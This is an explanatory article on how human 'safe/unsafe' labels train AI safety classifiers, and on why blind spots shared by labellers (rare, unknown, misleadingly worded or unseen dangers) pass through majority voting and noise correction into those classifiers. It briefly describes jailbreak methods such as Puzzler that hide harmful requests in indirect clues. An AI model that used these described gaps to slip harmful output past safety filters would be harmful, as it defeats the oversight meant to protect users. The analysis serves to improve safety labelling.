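# Training AI safety on human danger labels, and the blind spots those labels carry

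## What are danger labels, and how do they train a system?

A danger label is a mark, usually "safe" or "unsafe", that a person gives to an example such as a chatbot's reply, an image, a user's request or a self-driving car's planned manoeuvre. Developers collect these labels by the thousand and use them to train a safety classifier, a model that predicts whether a new example is unsafe. They use a classifier because nobody has managed to define a dangerous reply in program code, and no company can have a person read every reply before it goes out. The people who assign the labels are called labellers, or in some of the literature annotators, raters or crowdworkers.

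Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* that developers use labels in the training data, in the reward signal during training, and in evaluations of the resulting model. A mistake in the labels can therefore affect both the model and the tests meant to catch its faults.

### From written policy to combined label

*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), from Peking University, gives an unusually full account of the process. People labelled hundreds of thousands of chatbot replies, following a written policy that set out 14 categories of harm with notes and sample verdicts. In one sample, a user asks whether it is safe to eat 4000 mg of salt, and the chatbot replies that it is, as long as the user controls other sources of salt. The policy classes this reply as misinformation about ethics, law and safety and labels it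 "unsafe", because it is a scientific error and could cause an accident. But a reply that confuses the events of 6 January 2021 with a Ukrainian election is labelled "safe", because that factual error doesn't affect anyone's safety, legal position or morals.

A labeller reads the question and the reply together, checks the pair against each of the 14 categories, and marks it "safe" only if they find no risk under any of them. For the first two weeks, labellers instead gave a verdict and ranked the replies in a single pass, and the researchers rejected every batch. The researchers then split the verdict into 14 smaller questions, which raised agreement in the quality checks by about 15%.

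The contractor that supplied the labellers chose 70 people from a pool of roughly 200. Each had matched the researchers' answers on at least 90% of a test. The researchers then sampled at least a tenth of each batch and accepted it only if they agreed with 90% of the labels. These checks are serious by the standards of the field, but they only test whether the labellers agree with the researchers, not whether either group is right about what happens to people who eat the salt.

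Several people usually label each example. In BeaverTails, each question-answer pair received 3.34 labels on average, and labellers agreed on "safe" or "unsafe" 81.68% of the time. Developers typically settle disagreements by majority vote, then train on the winning label as if it were a fact about the reply.

### What the classifier learns

The classifier takes in the text and outputs a number *q* between 0 and 1. Training assigns a penalty of −log *q* if the label is "unsafe" and −log(1 − *q*) if it is "safe". An algorithm then adjusts the model over many examples to reduce the average penalty.

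Suppose that a share *p* of labellers would mark the salt reply unsafe. The average penalty for that reply is

−*p* log *q* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*),

and setting its derivative to zero gives *q* = *p*. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the score settles at the probability that a labeller would say "unsafe". (If the training set holds majority votes, it settles at the probability that the vote comes out "unsafe".)

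Danger itself appears nowhere in this calculation. To bring it in, let *d* be the probability that a reply is really dangerous, *s* the chance that a labeller marks a dangerous reply unsafe, and *f* the chance that a labeller marks a harmless one unsafe. Then

*p* = *s d* + *f* (1 − *d*).

*p* equals *d* for every reply only if *s* is 1 and *f* is 0, meaning that labellers are always right. Where labellers notice nothing wrong, *s* drops to the level of *f*, and the score is the same whether or not the reply is dangerous.

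*Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, from Google's comment-scoring service Perspective API, describes the service's scores as based on the "perceived impact" of a text in a conversation. That is nearly good enough for rudeness, since an insult hurts mostly because people perceive it as an insult, but bad medical advice can harm someone's health whether or not anyone perceives the danger.

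The 4000 mg of salt in the example question is under the World Health Organization's recommended limit for adults. WHO's *e-Library of Evidence for Nutrition Actions (eLENA)* gives that limit as 2 g of sodium a day, which corresponds to 5 g of salt. (4000 mg of sodium would be double the limit, and perhaps the policy's writers confused the two.) Labellers who followed the policy faithfully would all mark a defensible reply unsafe. Their labels would pass every quality check and train a classifier to score the reply close to 1. The result here would be a needless refusal, but with an error in the other direction, labellers would agree just as unanimously that a harmful dose was safe.

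### Thresholds, misses and false alarms

To act on a score, an operator needs a decision threshold, the value at which the system treats an example as unsafe. Coral, which makes comment software for news sites, set the default threshold for Perspective's scores at 0.8 and let each site change it.

Any threshold produces two kinds of error. A miss is an unsafe example that passes as safe, and a false alarm is a safe example that the system flags. Recall is the share of unsafe examples that the system catches. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WildGuard*, measured both errors by placing several classifiers around a chatbot called Tulu-2 and sending it 2,000 harmful and 250 benign prompts, all worded like attempts to trick a model. When a classifier detected harm in the prompt or the reply, a refusal replaced the reply. Their percentages translate into these counts:

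| Classifier used as filter | Harmful, refused | Harmful, answered (misses) | Benign, answered | Benign, refused (false alarms) | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 404 | 1,596 | 250 | 0 | 20.2% |
| WildGuard | 1,952 | 48 | 249 | 1 | 97.6% |
| Aegis-Guard, defensive | 1,752 | 248 | 210 | 40 | 87.6% |
| Aegis-Guard, permissive | 1,346 | 654 | 241 | 9 | 67.3% |

The counts describe the chatbot and the filter together, since Tulu-2 refused 404 of the harmful prompts unaided. The two versions of Aegis-Guard show the effect of changing the threshold for blocking. Labellers for the Aegis datasets may mark doubtful cases "Needs Caution", and Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) explain in *Aegis2.0* that a developer can treat that label defensively, as a reason to block, or permissively. In this test the defensive version had 406 fewer misses and 31 more false alarms than the permissive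 one. WildGuard had fewer misses and fewer false alarms than either version, so a better classifier can help more than a better-placed threshold.

Operators have a reason to tolerate some misses, since filters also block harmless messages. If a service handled a million messages a day and a thousand were harmful, a filter with WildGuard's rates would stop 976 of the harmful messages and about 4,000 harmless ones, because harmless messages are so much more common.

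The table also depends on somebody having decided beforehand which prompts were harmful. If 50 of the "benign" prompts that the chatbot answered were dangerous in a way nobody noticed, the table would still count those answers as successes. Its figures would stay the same, even though true recall would be 95.2%.

### Three uses of a trained classifier

Filtering is the simplest use, because it doesn't change the chatbot itself. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports that most closed models sold through a programming interface come with some built-in safety mechanism, such as a filter on inputs and outputs. A filter can replace a flagged reply with a refusal or, as Ji and colleagues propose, discard it and have the chatbot try again. But a filter covers only the categories it was trained on, and one trained on violence and hate speech has no category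 for an unauthorised refund. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) notes that Air Canada was legally responsible for refunds its chatbot had offered by mistake.

Developers can also use the labels to reward or penalise a model during training. Ji and colleagues trained a "cost model" to give unsafe replies a positive cost and safe ones a negative cost, then trained a chatbot to be helpful while keeping its cost down. An ordinary filter is poorly suited to this. Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026) argue in *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* that classifier scores tend to bunch near 0 and 1, which gives the model little indication of which of two bad replies is worse. The BeaverTails results are consistent with this. GPT-4 preferred the trained chatbot to the original on harmlessness in 82.57% of comparisons when the cost was learned partly from labellers'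 rankings, but in only 64.50% when the cost was the highest score from 14 category classifiers. Labelling mistakes also matter more in this use, because training moves the model towards whatever the labels mark as safe.

The newest use of danger labels is to block actions. An agent is a model that acts through software tools, such as by running code or calling another service, so its actions have to be checked before they happen. *AprielGuard* (2025), from the software company ServiceNow, describes a classifier that examines conversations, tool calls and the record of an agent's steps. Its training data is entirely synthetic, and language models wrote the unsafe examples for each category. The developers still used human judgement to choose the categories and types of attack.

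### The public datasets

Researchers still use BeaverTails, including Jiang and colleagues and Oesterling and colleagues in 2026. Its larger release has 333,963 labelled entries covering 99,734 distinct question-and-answer pairs. Each label applies to the whole pair, so a harmful question with a responsible answer counts as safe. In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues describe a newer related dataset with 265,000 pairs, 19 harm categories and three severity levels.

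WildGuardMix, the dataset behind the WildGuard classifier, has about 92,000 examples and separates three questions that BeaverTails merges or leaves out: whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the model refused. Most of its training labels come from GPT-4 or from the automated process that generated the examples. Rao and colleagues had people check 500 items, and GPT-4's labels matched the human majority 92% of the time on whether the prompt was harmful and 82% on whether the reply was. For the test set of 5,299 items, three people labeled each item. Their agreement on whether replies were harmful was 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

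Aegis 2.0 is smaller, at 34,248 samples, and more of its labels are human. Twelve labellers, all living in the United States, gave each sample at least three labels and agreed about 74% of the time. They judged whole dialogues. To label the reply alone, Ghosh and colleagues kept the human verdict if it was "safe". If it was "unsafe", they sent the reply to a jury of three AI models, since the chatbot might have properly refused a bad request. When they trained the classifier on the whole-dialogue labels instead, its F1 score for harmful replies on WildGuard's test fell from 0.753 to 0.511. F1 combines recall with the share of flagged examples that really are unsafe. Because the jury reviews only replies from dialogues that humans labelled "unsafe", it can correct false alarms but not harmful replies that the labellers missed.

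### Slips, values and blind spots

A labeller may mark a dangerous example "safe" by mistake. *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (2026), on labelling the manoeuvres of self-driving cars, describes labellers who overlooked a critical visual detail. Such mistakes vary from person to person, so extra labels tend to cancel them out. If each labeller independently errs on 10% of examples, a majority vote of three errs on 2.8% and a majority vote of five on 0.9%.

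Labellers can also see everything and still judge differently. The drivers who labelled those manoeuvres ranged from conservative to aggressive, so they may disagree about whether a gap is safe. Adding votes in such cases measures which view is more common, and Oesterling and colleagues warn that it can silence minority views. Unclear wording in the rules also causes problems. For example, a ban on "offensive language" leaves open whether a teacher may quote some. Oesterling and colleagues concede that clarifying such a rule often means choosing between values.

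Telling labelling mistakes from differences of judgement is hard in practice. For *Paved with True Intents* (2026), people relabelled borderline WildGuardMix prompts that a strong classifier had got wrong, and 27.5% of the prompts switched between safe and unsafe. That figure shouldn't be read as an error rate, because the prompts were chosen to be hard and the new labellers agreed with one another only moderately. Training on the new labels raised F1 slightly, from 0.800 to 0.811. *CourtGuard* (2026), after an audit of WildGuard labels, attributes many of the apparent errors to differing definitions, for instance of how to classify a reply that begins with a refusal and then complies.

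A blind spot is a kind of danger that labellers systematically miss because they lack knowledge, time or context. Oesterling and colleagues classify the causes of disagreement, so their scheme doesn't cover dangers that every labeller misses. The labels for these dangers are unanimous, and in a quality check they look like the best data in the set. Adding labellers with the same blind spot only makes the wrong answer look more certain. Training the labellers can help if somebody already knows what to look for. In the driving study, only one of the three researchers who labelled knew the full list of threats and its definitions. The other two at first produced noisier labels, closer to those of the non-researchers.

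The central question is whether a system trained on such labels can recognise dangers that none of its labellers know about. The calculation above suggests that it cannot if it fits its labels perfectly, because it then reproduces the labellers' judgement, blind spots included. Real classifiers do not fit perfectly. They start from language models already trained on a great deal of text (Mistral-7B, in WildGuard's case), and they have to extend a limited set of labels to examples that no labeller has marked. Their verdicts on those examples can differ from what a labeller would have said, for better or worse.

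## What do labellers fail to notice, and why?

Labellers miss dangers for four main reasons. A danger may be so rare that they stop expecting it, or they may never have learnt that it is dangerous. The wording of a reply may mislead them, or the evidence may lie outside what they can see. The best measurements come from other kinds of inspection, such as searching X-ray images or spotting hazards on building sites, because researchers there can check people's answers against a planted target or an expert list of hazards.

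### Rare dangers

People are more likely to miss something they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) notes that miss rates in experiments have risen from 10% to 30% or 40% when the only change was that the target appeared less often.

Signal detection theory separates two possible explanations. Sensitivity, written *d′*, measures how well a person can tell dangerous examples from harmless ones. The decision criterion, *c*, is the amount of evidence the person requires before answering "unsafe". Suppose each reply leaves a labeller with an impression of how dangerous it is, expressed as a number. Impressions of harmless replies scatter around −*d′*/2 and impressions of dangerous ones around +*d′*/2, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the labeller marks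 a reply unsafe when the impression exceeds *c*. The chance *s* of marking a dangerous reply unsafe and the chance *f* of marking a harmless one unsafe are then

*s* = Φ(*d′*/2 − *c*) and *f* = Φ(−*d′*/2 − *c*),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. With *d′* = 2 and *c* = 0, the labeller misses 16% of dangerous replies and flags 16% of harmless ones. If *c* rises to 0.5, the labeller misses 31% and flags 7%. The labeller can still tell the two kinds apart as well as before, but now wants more evidence.

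Rarity seems to act almost entirely on the criterion. Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons, from 29 publications, between searches in which 40–60% of trials contained a target and searches in which 1–30% did, most often 2–5%. They measured the difference with Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. For the criterion, *g* was −1.80 (95% confidence interval −2.14 to −1.46), meaning that people demanded much more evidence when targets were rare. For sensitivity, it was 0.13 (−0.11 to 0.37), which is consistent with no change. Each additional 10 percentage points of difference in target frequency between the two conditions was associated with a further criterion shift of about 0.54.

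The true effect may be somewhat smaller. Small studies tended to report larger shifts, which can be a sign that weaker results went unpublished, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had enough data to include. But the direction is hard to doubt, since the predicted range for a new study, −3.50 to −0.10, is entirely negative.

Raising the criterion makes sense if the aim is to minimise total errors. Suppose that 5% of replies are dangerous and *d′* is 2. The criterion that minimises total errors is then ln(0.95/0.05)/*d′*, or about 1.47. A labeller who adopts it labels about 96% of all replies correctly but misses 68% of the dangerous ones. Keeping *c* at 0 would reduce the misses to 16% of dangerous replies but lower overall accuracy to 84%. A quality check like the one for BeaverTails, which accepted a batch at 90% agreement, would reject the labels made with *c* at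 0 but accept those made with the higher criterion, as well as a batch in which every reply was marked "safe".

Developers deliberately collect prompts that provoke dangerous replies, which often makes those replies more common in a labelling queue. This only partly solves the problem of labellers missing rare dangers. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which people searched for two kinds of target at once, and their detection of each kind depended on how common that kind was. Even if half the replies in a queue were unsafe, a labeller who saw hundreds of insults and two wrong drug doses might still miss the doses.

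### When labellers get no feedback

In 22 of the 62 comparisons, researchers told people after each answer whether they had been right, and in 34 they gave no feedback. Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shift was 0.97 larger (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 1.86) with feedback after each answer than with none. When targets are rare, most feedback confirms that nothing was there, which probably strengthens people's expectation that nothing will be there next time. Feedback given only at the end of a block of trials had no reliable effect, but all the evidence for this comes from a single publication.

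Without feedback, people can drift the other way. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments by Levari and colleagues (2018) in which people sorted examples one at a time into categories. As examples of one category became rarer, people widened it to include examples they would previously have left out, an effect called prevalence-induced concept change. A labeller who saw fewer and fewer threats, for instance, might begin to mark rudeness as threatening. Lyu and colleagues (2021) later found that categories widened without feedback and narrowed with it. One explanation is that a long run of "no" answers makes people doubt their idea of what they are looking for, unless someone keeps confirming that the answers are right.

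Safety labelling usually resembles the version without feedback. For BeaverTails, for example, researchers checked a sample of each finished batch, so labellers could not get feedback from this check after each answer. Labellers who judge short replies one at a time against a vague category such as "harassment" are therefore more likely to drift towards too many "unsafe" labels than too few, though they may not drift at all. The evidence that categories widen is weaker outside simple sorting tasks. In studies of road hazards and of cancerous blood cells, withholding feedback removed the usual reluctance to report rare targets but did not reliably produce the opposite bias. In a study of skin lesions, the category widened slightly.

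Long examples are different because the labeller has to find the dangerous part before judging it, such as the one step that leaks a password in a record of 200 steps taken by an AI agent. Rarity still matters in searches without feedback. In one of Becker and colleagues' experiments, a group that received no feedback found a target more often after the researchers made it more common. Misses remain the greater worry for this kind of labelling.

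Either drift would make a reply's label depend on the other replies in the queue. If a developer improved a chatbot and sent its new replies for labelling, a widening category of "unsafe" could hide the improvement, because labellers would mark as unsafe some replies that they had passed the year before. If labellers instead became less willing to mark replies unsafe, the new chatbot would look safer than it was.

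### Planted examples as a remedy

Airports in many countries use a system called Threat Image Projection, which adds a fake gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a real bag and tells the screener afterwards that it was a test. Becker and colleagues tested whether such planted targets, which they call probe trials, help people find the real ones. In the first of four experiments, 102 students looked for a letter T among L-like shapes, and a T appeared in 10% of the ordinary trials. Adding 50 probe trials with feedback, either scattered through the session or grouped in the middle, increased the share of Ts that students found in the ordinary trials. False alarms stayed below 2.2%.

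In the second experiment, 160 students looked for either a T or an O, and the researchers varied how often each letter appeared in the probe trials. Detection of a letter tended to improve more the more often it appeared in those trials, and it didn't improve if the letter never appeared in them.

Eye tracking in the third experiment suggested why probes helped. The 32 students found 75.6% of the targets with probes and 68.0% without. With probes, they looked first at shapes resembling the letter that the probes usually contained, but they did not inspect more shapes before giving up. The share of targets they missed because they never looked at them fell from 17.8% to 12.5%, while the share they looked at but failed to recognise showed no reliable change.

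Becker and colleagues doubt that probes would work as well for baggage, where threats come in many shapes, though they allow that a varied set of weapons might alert people to weapons in general. A labelling team could mix known dangerous replies into the queue in the same way, which should help labellers catch more replies of the same kind. But the team can only plant examples of dangers it already knows about, so probes help with inattention but cannot uncover a danger that everyone on the team has overlooked.

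More training and more time have done little to stop people missing rare targets. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference in this tendency between novices and professionals such as radiologists and airport security officers, or between searches with and without time limits. Becker and colleagues list other attempts that failed, including making people wait before answering and showing them which parts of an image they had not yet looked at. Having a second person check each image helped in one study but not in another. Paying people for detections may do more, since Hadjipanayi and colleagues (2023) reported that rewards for finding rare targets reduced the tendency to miss them. A flat wage increase gives people no particular reason to lower their threshold for reporting a target.

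Another option is to change the question. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment by Taylor and colleagues in which people picked the item that most resembled the target instead of saying whether the target was present. The low-prevalence effect disappeared, but it returned when other researchers added a second step asking whether the chosen item was the target. Ranking replies from most to least harmful, as BeaverTails labellers did alongside their safety verdicts, may have a similar advantage, because labellers can rank replies without deciding how much evidence is enough. The developer still has to choose a cut-off later, but can set it once for everybody.

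### Dangers that labellers do not know about

Even an attentive labeller will miss a danger if they don't know it is one. Research with construction workers gives an idea of how uneven such knowledge can be. In *Hazard Recognition Patterns Demonstrated by Construction Workers* (Uddin, Albert and colleagues, 2020), 287 workers from 57 American workplaces each looked at two photographs, drawn at random from a set of 16, and reported every hazard they could find. In earlier research, 17 safety professionals had together listed 120 hazards in the photographs, using a classification based on the source of energy that could cause an injury. Uddin and colleagues left out three types with only one or two hazards each, which reduced the list to 115. For each remaining hazard, they calculated what share of the workers who saw the photograph reported it.

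| Type of hazard | Example | Hazards listed | Average share of workers reporting each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity | Unprotected edge | 46 | 60.1% |
| Electrical | Overhead power line | 9 | 44.5% |
| Temperature | Hot surface | 10 | 42.7% |
| Motion | Moving heavy equipment | 27 | 42.6% |
| Pressure | Unstable soil in a trench | 5 | 15.2% |
| Chemical | Fumes, asbestos | 13 | 8.5% |
| Radiation | Ultraviolet light from welding | 5 | 5.5% |

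Averaged over all 115 hazards, about 57% of workers did not report a given hazard, even though they had worked in construction for 13 years on average.

Majority voting raises the chance of detecting hazards that most labellers report and lowers it for hazards that most labellers miss. Suppose three workers examine each photograph independently and a hazard counts only if at least two report it. The chance of detecting a typical gravity hazard rises slightly, from 60% for one worker to 65% for the majority, while the chance for a typical chemical hazard falls from 8.5% to 2.1%.

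A worker may know that welding gives off ultraviolet light but not think it worth mentioning, so an unreported hazard does not always reflect a gap in knowledge. The professionals also had advantages over the workers, because they discussed the photographs with one another and used a classification that prompted them to consider each source of energy in turn. If all 17 professionals overlooked a hazard, it never entered the list, so nobody could lose marks for missing it.

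Uddin and colleagues cite earlier findings that people failed to recognise up to 33% of hazards in the United Kingdom, over 40% in the United States and up to 57% in Australia. Judging by their reference list, these figures come from Carter and Smith (2006), Albert, Hallowell and Kleiner (2014) and Bahn (2013). Bahn studied an underground mine, so the highest figure does not appear to describe construction workers. The percentages also depend on how each study counted hazards, which Uddin and colleagues do not explain. A more thorough list of hazards would raise the percentage missed. The figures support the claim that people overlook a large share of hazards, but they do not support a ranking of countries.

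Workers may recognise gravity hazards better than chemical ones because safety campaigns in the American construction industry have concentrated on falls, electrocution and moving objects. Uddin and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not test it, and it does not account for temperature hazards, which workers recognised fairly well without a comparable campaign. If this explanation is right, training does help workers recognise hazards, but mainly the ones it covers.

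Written checklists have the same weakness. Uddin and colleagues report a concern in the literature that checklists cause tunnel vision, in which workers look only for what is on the list and feel reassured once they have ticked everything off. In BeaverTails, splitting the safety verdict into 14 questions raised agreement between labellers by about 15%, but a measure of agreement can't show whether they noticed more or had all stopped looking for anything outside the 14 categories.

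When specialists already understand a danger, a developer has fairly straightforward remedies. It can train labellers to recognise the danger or pay specialists to judge the replies, such as pharmacists for replies about medicines. Extra time also helps if labellers are allowed to look things up and have some reason to do so. A labeller who doesn't suspect that a stated dose is wrong probably won't check it, even with plenty of time.

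### Misleading wording

Labellers may also judge a reply by its tone or vocabulary instead of by what it would enable someone to do. The most direct evidence comes from *CourtGuard* (2026), which describes a system that uses language models to review safety labels. One model argues that a reply is dangerous, another defends it, and a third gives a verdict, all with access to written safety policies. The researchers ran the system on 1,785 examples from eight test sets and examined cases where it disagreed with the existing label.

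Labellers marked some harmful replies as safe when the requests sounded professional. In one example, a user who claimed to be a researcher asked how to make fentanyl. The reply named ingredients and steps, and the labeller marked it "safe". Labellers also marked some harmless replies about sensitive subjects as "unsafe", including a description of the foxglove plant that mentioned it can be toxic and a reply that declined to call Trump voters a cult.

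The system raised the objections, but the researchers changed a label only if all three human auditors agreed with the system's reasoning. This happened for 22 of 150 labels (14.67%) in the BeaverTails sample and 39 of 270 (14.44%) in the sample from ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Across all eight sets, the number of examples labelled "unsafe" fell from 817 to 799, so the auditors corrected more false alarms than misses.

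These percentages are not error rates. The audit reviewed only cases where the system and the original labellers disagreed, so it could not find blind spots that the two shared. The auditors also read the system's arguments before deciding, which may have swayed them. And the judging model was instructed to ignore descriptions such as "hypothetical" or "educational", so it was bound to disagree with any labeller who gave weight to the stated purpose of a request.

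Many of the label changes were unrelated to misleading wording. *CourtGuard* attributes most of those in BeaverTails to differences in what the label covers and in how the policies define harm. In ToxicChat, some entries had no chatbot reply. The original label could reflect a toxic request, but the auditors were judging replies and counted an empty one as safe.

The paper doesn't report how many labels changed because of professional framing. It gives five examples of violations that labellers marked safe in HarmBench, a test set of attempts to trick chatbots, and only two of the five requests mention a profession. At least one correction is debatable. When a user asked how to find "chop shops", which dismantle stolen cars, the reply suggested contacting the police and the motor vehicle department, but the auditors changed the label from "safe" to "unsafe".

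WildGuard, which was not used to choose the disputed labels, provides some independent support for the corrections. Its labels matched 80% of the original labels in the BeaverTails sample and 89% of the corrected ones. The two systems could reflect the same assumptions about harm, but the increase would be surprising if the changes were arbitrary.

A separate part of the same research suggests that people judge harmful requests less reliably when the wording looks innocent. Three people labelled replies to nine sets of prompts, most of them attempts to trick a chatbot. They were unanimous on 87.7% of examples on average, but on only 64% for a method called Puzzler, which hints at a harmful request through indirect clues without stating it. The remaining examples show disagreement rather than a blind spot, since at least one person answered differently from the others.

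Training labellers and giving them more time is more promising here than for rare dangers, because everything they need is in the text. A rule can require labellers to consider what a reader could do with the reply, whatever reason the user gives for wanting it. The audit suggests people change their minds when they examine an example slowly with the policy in front of them, although it did not test which part of the procedure made the difference. Paying labellers per example would work against this, because it rewards quick judgments.

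### Information that labellers never see

Sometimes labellers miss a danger because nothing in the example reveals it. For example, when an AI agent installs a software package with an ordinary name, the labeller sees the command but not the package's code. If one such package in a thousand is malicious, a labeller with perfect judgement will mark every installation "safe", be right 99.9% of the time and miss every malicious package.

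Labellers also can't see some facts about the user or the future. A dose that is safe for most people can harm someone who takes a second medicine, and a labeller can't look up the interaction if the user mentioned that medicine in a different conversation. An agent that deletes old backups causes no harm until a disk fails weeks later.

Researchers have measured this cause less directly than the others, but something similar happens on building sites. Many crews write a job hazard analysis before they start, listing what could go wrong. Uddin and colleagues report two known weaknesses of the method. Workers often cannot predict how conditions will change as the job proceeds, and a crew's analysis leaves out hazards created by other crews nearby. The study's own photographs may illustrate the problem too. They showed work such as drilling and cutting, yet the 17 professionals listed only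 one noise hazard across all 16 photographs, perhaps because they could not hear the work.

When the screen doesn't show enough to judge whether something is dangerous, it helps to let labellers see more, for example by opening the package, reading the user's earlier messages or running the code on an isolated computer. More training, time or pay won't help if the screen stays the same. At most, a well-trained labeller will recognise that the information is insufficient, and a form that offers only "safe" and "unsafe" gives them no way to record that. If harm happens after the labelling is finished, somebody has to find out what happened and correct the label.

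## How does a blind spot pass from the labels into a classifier?

A classifier learns the patterns that connect examples to their labels, so labelling mistakes do lasting damage when they follow a pattern. Suppose instead that labellers miss one threat in ten at random. Of 1,000 replies containing threats, they mark about 900 "unsafe" and 100 "safe", and nothing in the text distinguishes the two groups. The classifier therefore learns to give threats an "unsafe" score near 0.9. With a decision threshold of 0.5, it flags all 1,000, including the 100 that labellers missed.

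Suppose labellers miss nine in ten replies that give a wrong drug dose, because few of them know the correct dose. The classifier's score for these replies settles near 0.1, so it passes all of them, including the few that labellers caught. Ten times as much data would only bring the two scores closer to 0.9 and 0.1.

Random errors do cancel out in practice. In *Improving crowdsourcing for AI through cognitive-inspired data engineering*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) asked online workers whether photographs of white blood cells showed blast cells, which can be a sign of leukaemia. Labels pooled from five workers' judgements were 73.5% accurate, and an image classifier trained on those labels was 81.1% accurate on new images.

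### Kinds of label noise

Researchers call mistakes in labels "label noise" and classify it by what the chance of a mistake depends on. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, give the usual definitions:

- Symmetric noise gives every label the same chance of being wrong.
- Class-dependent noise has a separate error rate for each true class. Labellers might miss 20% of unsafe replies and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones, but every unsafe reply has the same 20% chance of slipping through.
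- Example-dependent noise (the papers say "instance-dependent") has an error rate that also varies with the example, so labellers might miss 5% of threats and 90% of wrong doses.

Label noise is class-dependent when the chance of a wrong label depends only on the reply's true class, not on its text. Formally, P(*ỹ* | *x*, *y*) = P(*ỹ* | *y*), where *x* is the reply, *y* its true class and *ỹ* the label it receives. A blind spot violates this condition because the labels are wrong on a recognisable kind of reply.

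### What majority voting does to a blind spot

Imagine 10,000 replies, of which 200 are openly unsafe, 100 are covertly unsafe and 9,700 are harmless. Each labeller catches 95% of the open kind and 10% of the covert kind. Three people label each reply independently, nobody flags a harmless reply, and the majority decides. If a labeller catches a reply with probability *s*, the chance that at least two of three do so is

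*s*³ + 3*s*²(1 − *s*).

This is 99.3% for *s* = 0.95 and 2.8% for *s* = 0.10. The final labels therefore mark about 199 open replies and 3 covert ones as unsafe, and the other 97 covert replies as harmless.

A classifier that copied these labels perfectly would score 100% on a test set labelled in the same way, but its true recall would be about 67%, since it would catch roughly 201 of the 300 unsafe replies. Its accuracy would be 99% even when measured against correct labels, so accuracy alone could look reassuring.

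A real classifier generalises from its labels instead of copying them. If three covert replies are marked unsafe and 97 similar ones are marked safe, the training algorithm can't distinguish the three from labelling mistakes. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the classifier would probably classify correctly the one or two open replies that were mislabelled, but it would also classify as safe the three covert replies that were correctly marked unsafe. Its recall would still be about 67%.

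A developer could instead treat a reply as unsafe if any labeller flags it. The chance of catching a reply is then 1 − (1 − *s*)³, which is 27.1% for the covert kind. The table compares the two rules. Its last column assumes that each labeller flags 2% of harmless replies, rather than none.

| Rule | Open kind caught (of 200) | Covert kind caught (of 100) | True recall | Harmless replies flagged, at 2% per labeller |
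|---|---|---|---|---|
| One labeller | 190 | 10 | 66.7% | 194 |
| Majority of three | 199 | 3 | 67.1% | 11 |
| Majority of five | 200 | 1 | 66.9% | 1 |
| Any of three | 200 | 27 | 75.7% | 570 |
| Any of five | 200 | 41 | 80.3% | 932 |

Adding more votes under majority rule barely changes recall, because it removes the last misses of open unsafe replies but also most of the rare catches of covert ones. The single-vote rule finds more covert replies, but with three labellers it catches only about 26 more unsafe replies while adding about 560 false alarms. Someone would have to review the flagged replies before using them as training labels, and a reviewer with the same blind spot would discard the covert ones.

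These figures also depend on the votes being independent. A catch rate of 10% could mean that each labeller has a one-in-ten chance of catching any given covert reply. It could also mean that ten of the 100 covert replies contain an obvious clue that everyone notices, and that nobody notices anything wrong with the other 90. In that case, the single-vote rule catches only those ten replies, however many people vote.

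### Why standard corrections don't reach it

Class-dependent noise is fairly easy to undo if its rates are known. Rearranging the earlier formula for a classifier's score, *p* = *s d* + *f* (1 − *d*), gives the probability of danger:

*d* = (*p* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*).

If 80% of unsafe replies and 5% of harmless ones are labeled "unsafe" (*s* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.05), a score of 0.425 means that a reply is as likely to be unsafe as harmless, so moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.425 corrects the classifier. With more than two classes, researchers put the error rates in a table called a transition matrix. *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (2026) examines two standard methods that use it. Forward correction applies the matrix to the model's predictions before comparing them with the labels, and backward correction uses the inverse of the matrix to adjust the training penalties.

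In the example of the 10,000 replies, *f* is 0 and majority labels catch 67.1% of unsafe replies on average. Dividing the scores by 0.671 gives an open reply an impossible 148% probability of being unsafe and a covert reply a 4% probability. The correction is too strong for open replies and far too weak for covert ones. Dividing by 0.028 would correct the scores of covert replies, but that requires already knowing which replies are covert and how often labellers miss them.

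Developers usually don't know the average rate either and have to estimate it from the labels. Some early methods relied on anchor points, which are cases that almost certainly belong to one class. In this example, the highest-scoring replies are all openly unsafe and have scores of about 0.993. A method that used them as anchor points would estimate that the labels miss fewer than 1% of unsafe replies.

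*Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* describes identifying example-dependent noise as generally ill-posed without strong assumptions, meaning that the data alone cannot determine the answer. If labellers mark three of 100 similar replies "unsafe", they could have missed 97 dangerous replies, or they could equally have labelled all 100 correctly because only three were dangerous.

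Class-dependent methods can still help when error rates vary. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) calls the class-dependent assumption standard and notes that it has worked in practice even where noise may differ between examples. A possible reason, based on the arithmetic above, is that correcting with the average rate lowers the threshold from 0.5 to about 0.34. The classifier would then flag a kind of danger that the labels catch 40% of the time, but would still miss one that they catch 2.8% of the time. On medical images, *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) found that transition-matrix methods performed substantially worse under example-dependent noise than under symmetric noise.

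The theory in *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) requires the labels' miss rate and false-alarm rate to add up to less than 1 for every example, not just on average. The covert replies barely meet this condition, with a sum of 0.972. If the final labels also flagged 3% of the harmless replies that look the same, the sum would exceed 1, and an "unsafe" label would be slightly more common on the harmless replies than on the dangerous ones.

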